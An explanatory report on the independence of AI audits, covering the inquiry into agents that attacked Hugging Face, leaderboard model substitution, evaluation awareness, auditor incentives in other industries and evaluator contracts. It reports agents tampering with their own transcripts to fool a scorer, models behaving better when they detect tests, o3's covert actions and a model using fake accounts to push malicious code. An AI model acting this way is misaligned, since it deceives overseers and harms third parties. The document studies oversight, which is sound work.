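On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators received and when. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

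| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries | What the investigators learned about their evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 280 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | They could not tell how complete it was |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Most of the activity in the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The transcripts were nearly complete, but agents had faked parts of some |

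A transcript is a log of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen the first few hundred transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to pick out bad behaviour rather than hide it. To find out what the search had missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and they could trace only three of these. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

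For the third visit, OpenAI supplied the transcripts of every agent that a simple search could connect to the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely or certain author. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

This is about the best check an auditor can make on records that the company selects. Its weakness is that OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but faking two matching sets of records that size would have been very difficult. OpenAI also deserves credit for confirming that its first dataset was inadequate.

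The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully tampered with their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made the log show a false result for a command, or show one command while the machine ran another. The tampering they found was small in scale and easy to spot, and it was aimed at the benchmark's scorer, not human investigators. But if the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, it would have missed the tampering, even if the company had been entirely honest.

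Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming. However, they could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from testing what the model would do in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

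The three investigators also could not read all the evidence themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run the other 5% or so of the attacking agents. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One did not make clear that a change an attacking agent had submitted to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptively labelled. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that Sol deliberately misled them. An auditor in this position would do well to repeat part of the analysis with another developer's model.

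OpenAI also limited the inquiry to events from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' continuing compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or the quality of its own investigation and planned fixes. The inquiry therefore gave a good account of the agents' conduct but little information about how far OpenAI was to blame.

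The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the unreleased model had been trained and used, along with some figures and methods. On the first page, the investigators state that, except where noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Every redacted audit should include a statement like this because, although it can't show readers what is missing, investigators would have to lie to conceal an important cut.

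Besides the redactions, OpenAI commented on several drafts, and Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They also say they worried that a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but their account shows how a company can influence an auditor without making threats or demands. Readers can't judge how much the changes in emphasis mattered because they don't have the earlier drafts.

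The investigators published on 26 August without having seen OpenAI's own account, which was released at the same time. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that their "third-party assessment" informed the company's analysis. The inquiry's scope did not include checking OpenAI's claims, though a reader might take this statement as a sign that the investigators endorsed them.

OpenAI cooperated well, but it controlled the terms. It provided more time and data than it had first agreed to, and nothing in the inquiry's report suggests that it hid evidence. A less willing company could have used the same terms to stop after the first visit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators publish.

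### Llama 4 and the Leaderboard Illusion

Meta's conduct in 2025 is harder to defend. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into ratings. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model second on the leaderboard.

That rating belonged to a different version of Maverick from the one people could download. Meta's announcement described the rated version as an "experimental" chat version, and a note said that Meta had optimised it for conversation. When LMArena later ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

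LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge for themselves, added the released version and updated its rules. Meta replied that it experimented with many custom variants, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta as its chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had fallen out with Meta's leadership over its direction, but his account is consistent with what outsiders had already found.

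This was model substitution, although Meta partly disclosed it in small print. The disclosure makes it less serious than Volkswagen's concealment, but most people who saw the ranking would not have read the note. Leaderboards should list a score under a product's name only if the public can get the version that earned it, a rule that would have prevented the confusion.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which appeared later the same month, examined how LMArena let developers test unreleased models under code names and then choose which to release, without publishing scores for the rest. The researchers crawled the site and found 43 of these private models from Meta, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete with Meta's, though the count doesn't depend on their opinion of Meta.

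Testing many variants can inflate a score even if none of them is tuned to please voters. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good models, and random variation in the votes gives each rating an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high. The simulated company that drew five estimates and reported the best one did the same thing. New votes after release would gradually remove the advantage, but the launch publicity would already have had its effect.

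LMArena disputed the study's conclusions. It said its policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to any developer, and that developers who chose to submit fewer models were not being treated unfairly. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public could not use. Its defense has some merit, since a company that tries 27 variants and releases the best one may have a better product, and learning what users like is a legitimate reason to test. But to interpret the winner's score, readers need to know how many variants the developer tried, and LMArena could publish that number without revealing anything else about the models.

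LMArena has since become a company, with investors and a paid evaluation service for AI developers. It therefore has the same conflict of interest as other auditors paid by the firms they assess.

### Models that recognise tests

People at Meta chose which version to submit, but even without any such decision, test results can misrepresent how a model normally behaves. A model may detect that it is probably being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The auditor may then get a misleading result even if the company provides the right model, full access and honest answers.

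An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour. The researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed its remarks about possibly being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that auditors with ordinary black-box access cannot run this experiment because they cannot edit the model's reasoning.

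Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal test awareness. Anthropic looked for signs of it inside its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and stated awareness in 0.8%. A decline in stated awareness is therefore hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have been worse at detecting tests, or less likely to mention the ones it detected.

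In 41–51% of samples, Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Even if it always behaved well in such cases, and the same share applied to the label-falsification test, its falsification rate in the remaining runs would be only about 0.35%, far below Sol's 36%. Test awareness could explain the whole improvement only if Astra recognised the test in more than 99% of runs and did not mention it in roughly half of them. That seems unlikely, so Astra probably did improve on this test. But Apollo is right that this result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

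AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the tests. AISI and Anthropic have also disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, which had used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code during an AISI evaluation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two possible explanations were better training and awareness of the test. A company naturally prefers the first explanation, and a black-box test can't show which is correct.

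Models may also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks and changed only the user's apparent identity. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but newer ones no longer do.

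None of these findings shows that a company trained its model to recognise auditors, which would be audit manipulation much like Volkswagen's. Without such training, a company's responsibility depends on what it knows and what it lets auditors check. In its own experiments, Anthropic has suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness and seen some kinds of misbehaviour increase. Apollo argues that when a company uses such methods, outside auditors should get equivalent tools. The request is reasonable, although Apollo would benefit from better access. A company that saw worse behaviour with the signals suppressed, but reported only the results without suppression, would be hiding evidence.

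More realistic tests help somewhat. AISI rebuilt its testing environment so that models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run there from records of real use. But AISI reported that models, when asked, could still identify the alignment tests, apparently because of the content of the tasks themselves. OpenAI has tried replaying real conversations with the new model in place of the old one. In about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from its own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Real conversations should be harder for a model to recognise as a test, but the company holds them, so an outside auditor using this method would again depend on the company to supply a fair sample.

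## Studies from other industries of who chooses and pays the auditor

The AI cases don't show how an audit would have turned out if somebody other than the company had chosen or paid the auditor, because nobody has run the same AI audit both ways. Researchers have compared such arrangements in other industries. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

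### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered industrial plants that were likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send their report to the plant and the state regulator.

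The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. A firm that filed a false report could lose its certification.

The prices suggest that these rules did not work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Most of the plants were textile plants, where doing the work properly cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Anyone buying an AI audit could likewise compare the fee with the cost of the tests.

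### The trial

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
- Central payment: a pool of money raised for the study paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and a small profit.
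- Back-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

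Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne dust, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' dust readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. An auditor inventing a reading would presumably choose one low enough to pass but not so low that it looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put the plant within the limit.

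The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some of the gap between the auditors' and back-checkers' results may not be the auditors' fault. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were, so they could have run their filters properly just for the auditor's visit. But plants scheduled their audits in advance under both systems, so advance notice doesn't explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new system. It also doesn't explain why auditors charged less than the tests cost.

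### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Plants under the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

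The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants more than ten times over a limit, compared with under 10% for plants less than 1.5 times over. More truthful audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

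Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the effect could weaken if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the result doesn't depend on better firms having joined the new system. Extra income and the knowledge of being studied are also unlikely explanations, because either should have made auditors more honest at all their plants.

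The evidence on accuracy pay, which began a year later than the rest, is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started, with no such jump at the other plants. However, all the auditors under the new system became eligible at once, so another change that January could have caused the jump. The evidence on back-checks alone is weaker still. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently back-checked one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

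Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or return some of it to the plant. Checks are less effective if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not afford to do the tests. This argument is convincing, but the trial did not establish it. A government that adopted central payment alone could not expect an 80% fall in false reports.

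### Supply-chain auditors

Clothing and toy brands commonly hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, looking for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. The statistical model compared different audits of the same factory, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, such as industry or location.

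Auditors reported 8% fewer violations (about 5.9 instead of 6.5) when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses reported about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two.

Nobody assigned the payer at random, and the study had no back-checks, so the lower count could mean the factory really was better. For instance, a brand might have asked a factory to start paying once its conditions improved. Short and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such hidden differences, though their interviews suggested that brands did not decide this way. The repeat-visit result is open to a similar doubt because factories tend to improve from one audit to the next, so the model controls for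 how many times the company had already audited the factory.

An 8% difference looks small beside the Gujarat result, but the two studies measured different things. The supply-chain study also could not detect the harm from factories switching to more lenient firms, because one company did all the audits. Other research suggests that such switching matters. Raji and colleagues cite studies in which car owners who could choose their inspectors picked lenient ones and tended not to return to emissions-testing stations that had failed their cars. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of research on auditors in several fields, concludes that auditors are more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client or could sell it other services.

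Raji and colleagues describe the evidence on compulsory auditor rotation as mixed, although those findings seem to favour changing auditors regularly. A new auditor has no personal ties to the company but doesn't know how it works. They note that an auditor could need a long time just to understand the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform.

### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

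Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged investors for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two largest agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. An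 improvement in the bonds would not explain why S&P's ratings caught up, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

The main rival explanation for the rise in S&P's ratings is that a company tells more to an agency it has hired. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a contract with the issuer should give the agency more private information. Bonsall found that agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies that charged investors.

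Jiang and colleagues report that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. The link with fees suggests that S&P was pleasing its customers. The link with credit quality is weaker evidence of this, because private information could also have raised the ratings, and it probably matters most for risky borrowers. Both explanations could well be partly right. A scheme that takes the choice of auditor away from an AI company should therefore also give the auditor a right to information, since the new auditor may otherwise be less biased but know too little.

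Removing the conflict of interest also doesn't make auditors competent. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that agencies inflate ratings to win business but argues that removing this incentive would not make ratings accurate. The supply-chain result on training suggests the same.

### Paying auditors to catch unsafe companies

Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Both eyes open*, use a mathematical model to argue that a government bounty for every unsafe company caught would fail to make AI auditors try harder.

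In the model, each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but makes a loss of 1 unless the government helps, while a poor auditor catches none and breaks even. AI companies see which kind of auditor they face, then decide whether to develop their systems safely, which is slower. Some companies always develop safely, some never do, and others do so only when the auditor is good.

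Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to spend 1.2 per company. It can pay that sum as a bounty, or it can pay every auditor in advance and take the money back from any that miss an unsafe company. They call the second scheme "vigilant incentives". The auditor's profits follow from their formulas:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
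|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Good auditing is never profitable with a bounty of 1.2. With a bounty of 2, it is profitable only while companies are always unsafe. Once companies learn to act safely in front of good auditors, those auditors catch nobody and lose 1, whatever the size of the bounty. They then stop investing, and companies could go back to cutting corners. Under vigilant incentives, a good auditor keeps its payment when companies act safely, so it profits from deterring unsafe behavior.

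The bottom row shows a weakness of vigilant incentives. If companies are always safe, a poor auditor earns more than a good one because there is nothing to miss. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies that copied their more successful peers, many auditors invested in good tools where it mattered most, but some became complacent, and unsafe companies reappeared.

The Gujarat scheme was much closer to vigilant incentives than to a bounty. Auditors received a fee whatever they found and earned less if back-checks contradicted their reports, so an auditor who truthfully reported a clean plant could earn the top rate. As the model predicts for this kind of payment, auditors did better work and some plants polluted less in response. But the trial did not test a bounty, so it can't confirm that bounties fail. Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up noticeably, which suggests that companies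 are less responsive than those in the model.

The model leaves out the main problem in Gujarat, that plants could choose a lenient auditor. It also assumes that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed an unsafe company. Officials in Gujarat could learn this within weeks from a second measurement, but a dangerous flaw in an AI system might stay hidden for years, and by then the auditor could have spent the money or gone out of business. Bova and colleagues say that governments would need a strong capacity to monitor the AI market, and the scheme's success seems to depend largely on that.

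### How far the remedies transfer to AI

AI audits have the same kind of conflict of interest, which is the best argument for trying these remedies on them. The audited company usually picks and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next time. Raji and colleagues surveyed American audit schemes in fields from organic food to greenhouse gases. Six of the schemes used private third-party auditors, and in all six the audited company chose and paid the auditor. Illinois has kept this arrangement for AI by having developers hire their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues believe that this conflict of interest exists in every third-party audit market, but caution that their results may not hold in other sectors.

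Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also propose an oversight board modelled on the body that inspects US accounting firms. Assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund are the easiest parts of the Gujarat package to copy, because neither requires agreement on how to measure AI safety.

Back-checks are much harder to copy for advanced AI models, because two honest teams can reach very different answers. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures to measure dust against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. By contrast, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. If a second team had counted it differently, a Gujarat-style bonus would have penalised one of the teams for a reasonable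 decision. According to a Lawfare article on cybersecurity, Lesley McAllister, a law professor who studied third-party enforcement for the US government, warned that auditors' findings become less reliable and less consistent without objective standards.

A back-check also catches a dishonest auditor more easily than a dishonest company. The engineering colleges could take their own sample from the chimney, but whoever checks an AI auditor's work usually has to ask the company for access. If the company gives both of them the same doctored model, their results will agree, and the accuracy bonus will reward two auditors who have been fooled. Testing from ordinary accounts would avoid this for a public chatbot, but for a hiring tool the second team would need a legal right to draw its own sample of the employer's records. The company would also have to keep the audited version available until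 the back-check, or any difference the second team finds might only reflect an update.

There may also be too few AI auditors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the study, and the back-checkers came from colleges that never audited such plants. Only a handful of organisations test the most advanced AI models before release. If METR checked Apollo Research's work this year and Apollo checked METR's the next, both would have a reason to be lenient. Random assignment among three or four candidates could also send a specialist in AI deception to a test that needs a biologist. A regulator could instead draw at random from those qualified for each test, though for some tests only one might qualify.

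Cost seems a smaller obstacle. Repeating 20% of the tests adds roughly 20% to the cost of testing, and a company that can afford to train an advanced model can presumably afford that too. The Gujarat pool came from research funds, so somebody would still have to collect the money. A levy on developers would be the obvious source, provided they could not withhold it after a bad report.

Better audits may also change little if nobody acts on them. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants. New York City has enforced its law on hiring tools far less strictly, so an employer there would have less reason to respond to an honest audit than the plants in Gujarat did.

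Even so, New York's bias audits would be a good place to try the full set of reforms, because they use an agreed calculation. The city could assign auditors at random to half of the employers and have a second firm recalculate a sample of the results from the original applicant records. That might catch the arithmetic errors that Gerchick and colleagues found, and any deliberate omissions. For advanced models, a more modest back-check is possible now. A second team could mark a random sample of the first team's test transcripts without knowing the first team's verdicts. This would show how often two auditors agree about the same behaviour, though it would not expose a company that had supplied the wrong model.

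## Contracts between AI companies and their auditors

A private contract with the company usually sets what a commissioned auditor may see and publish, unless someone else assigns and pays the auditor, as the researchers did in Gujarat. These contracts are rarely public, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's agreements with the organisations that test its models before release.

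### What OpenAI's 2025 contracts let auditors publish

The appendix contains three excerpts. The first two call the auditor a "Supplier", while the third mentions a "Researcher", so they probably come from at least two kinds of contract. A Supplier may use its results in research and academic publications if it meets all of these conditions:

- The use is not commercial.
- The publication discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has agreed to this in writing beforehand.
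- OpenAI has reviewed the publication and approved it in writing.

An auditor therefore needs approval even for a report that contains nothing confidential. OpenAI describes the review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit it to those purposes. They also set no deadline, so OpenAI could block a report by never answering.

The contract defines confidential information very broadly, to cover whatever OpenAI tells the auditor about its business and technology, the auditor's own work product, and the terms of the contract. An auditor who wanted to warn readers about the approval clause would have needed permission to mention it.

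Unreleased models and their outputs are also confidential, along with anything the auditor discovers by using them. A model stops being "non-public" once OpenAI has released it, but the definition also covers individual "versions and snapshots". If an auditor tests one snapshot and OpenAI later launches a slightly different version, the contract, read literally, keeps the auditor's results confidential even after the launch, because the public never got the tested snapshot. The same applies to "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests and which OpenAI provides to some auditors so that they can measure dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI cancelled a launch because of a bad result, the auditor could not tell anyone why without permission.

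The Researcher excerpt is looser:

| What the auditor wants to publish | Supplier excerpts | Researcher excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Results from a version the public can use | Needs written approval | Not confidential if the publication is noncommercial research |
| Results from an unreleased version | Needs written approval | Needs written approval for two years, or longer if it is a trade secret |
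| The terms of the contract | Needs written permission | Not mentioned |

Two years is a long wait because the company will probably have replaced the model by then. The Researcher excerpt also permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the auditor tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. It has no equivalent exception for an auditor who voluntarily alerts a regulator.

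Although OpenAI has these powers by contract, it has approved substantial reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. METR's later account of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that OpenAI made little or no use of its veto. But the approved reports can't show how many others OpenAI rejected or how many auditors softened a draft before submitting it.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It promises that no payment depends on the results. This is a good rule, although it appears in the accompanying post and not in the published excerpts. The rule protects an assessor's fee for the current audit, but OpenAI could still choose not to hire the assessor again after an unfavorable result. Gujarat's auditors had the same problem.

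### The 2026 dispute over publication rights

Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal would give evaluators "embedded" in AI companies roughly the same access as employees and let them publish their key findings "without editorial control". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. Within a week, outside experts responded with a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such work (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026).

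OpenAI published its own principles on September 22, endorsing "editorial independence" for assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. This is a real change from the 2025 contracts, because an approval clause lets the company stop a whole report, while a redaction request concerns particular passages and the auditor can publish the rest.

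A statement of principles does not change a contract, however. OpenAI announced on the same day that outsiders would test its models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). The value of editorial independence depends on who has the final say when an auditor rejects a redaction request, and an auditor could not know that until it saw a draft agreement.

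Both companies were less generous in negotiations than in their public statements. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that they had wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8 (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). These are anonymous accounts of unfinished bargaining, and companies often open with demands they expect to drop, but both companies reportedly still held this position about three weeks after Altman's pledge.

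Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but that it initially kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

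Anthropic's distinction makes some sense, because a company can't yet know whether a new firm handles secrets carefully. But a firm that must earn its editorial freedom has a reason to go easy on the company in its first reports. In September Anthropic had named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Faculty, although Anthropic said when announcing the deal that evaluations should not be funded this way.

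Reports conflict about a contract that Reuters saw. Stan writes that it lets review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes contracts that forbid this. Radar Digital's version fits the terms OpenAI has published, and it would be surprising if any AI company signed the contract Stan describes.

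### Why the companies want control

Besides embarrassing test results, an embedded evaluator may see how an AI company trains its models, which experiments failed and what it plans to release. Even a casual remark that an expensive method doesn't work could save a rival months of effort. Reuters' sources said the companies were worried about evaluators taking proprietary information to competitors. Both companies may soon sell shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars, so even a small leak could be costly.

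Ordinary confidentiality clauses don't fully protect a company's secrets. The company can sue after a leak, but competitors will still have the information. If someone who worked on an evaluation changes jobs, it is also hard to prove that the new employer got an idea from them. Most evaluation organizations are small non-profits that could never pay for the damage. Companies will therefore want to prevent leaks, and the obvious way is to review the text before publication.

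Evaluations also carry security risks. According to Newsquawk, a financial news service, OpenAI said in 2026 that two external testing partners had identified new cybersecurity incidents involving its latest models, and that it would review the scope and safeguards of third-party testing. In a cyber evaluation, a model is told to attack computer systems, often with its safeguards switched off, so a mistake in the auditor's set-up can harm people who have no part in the test. The company would reasonably want a say in where such tests run, who can see the model and when details of a flaw become public.

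These are good reasons to screen staff, secure the premises and delay some publications, but weaker reasons to let a company veto an auditor's conclusions. An incident during testing is a reason to isolate the test environment better. An auditor can also report that a model deceives its users without revealing how the company built it.

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, the rewards that a company uses in training are among its most valuable secrets, but under OpenAI's September principles, assessors should check whether training rewards deception. An auditor who found that it did would struggle to give convincing evidence without describing the rewards.

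The companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring those evaluators from working at two labs at once. An observer might catch someone copying files, but would also make it harder for staff to speak candidly. The ban seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would shrink an already tiny pool of auditors and leave each one dependent on a single client.

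### The terms OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Two of them have described their terms in some detail.

Transluce will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce has editorial control over its report and takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. In return, Transluce can publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals and redactions affected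 its conclusions.

The agreement still bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce's staff will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap, and on this point the 2026 agreement is hardly better than the 2025 contracts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran mostly on an unreleased model, and an auditor who found similar behaviour under these terms presumably could not report it publicly. However, a complete, unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management would learn of the problem.

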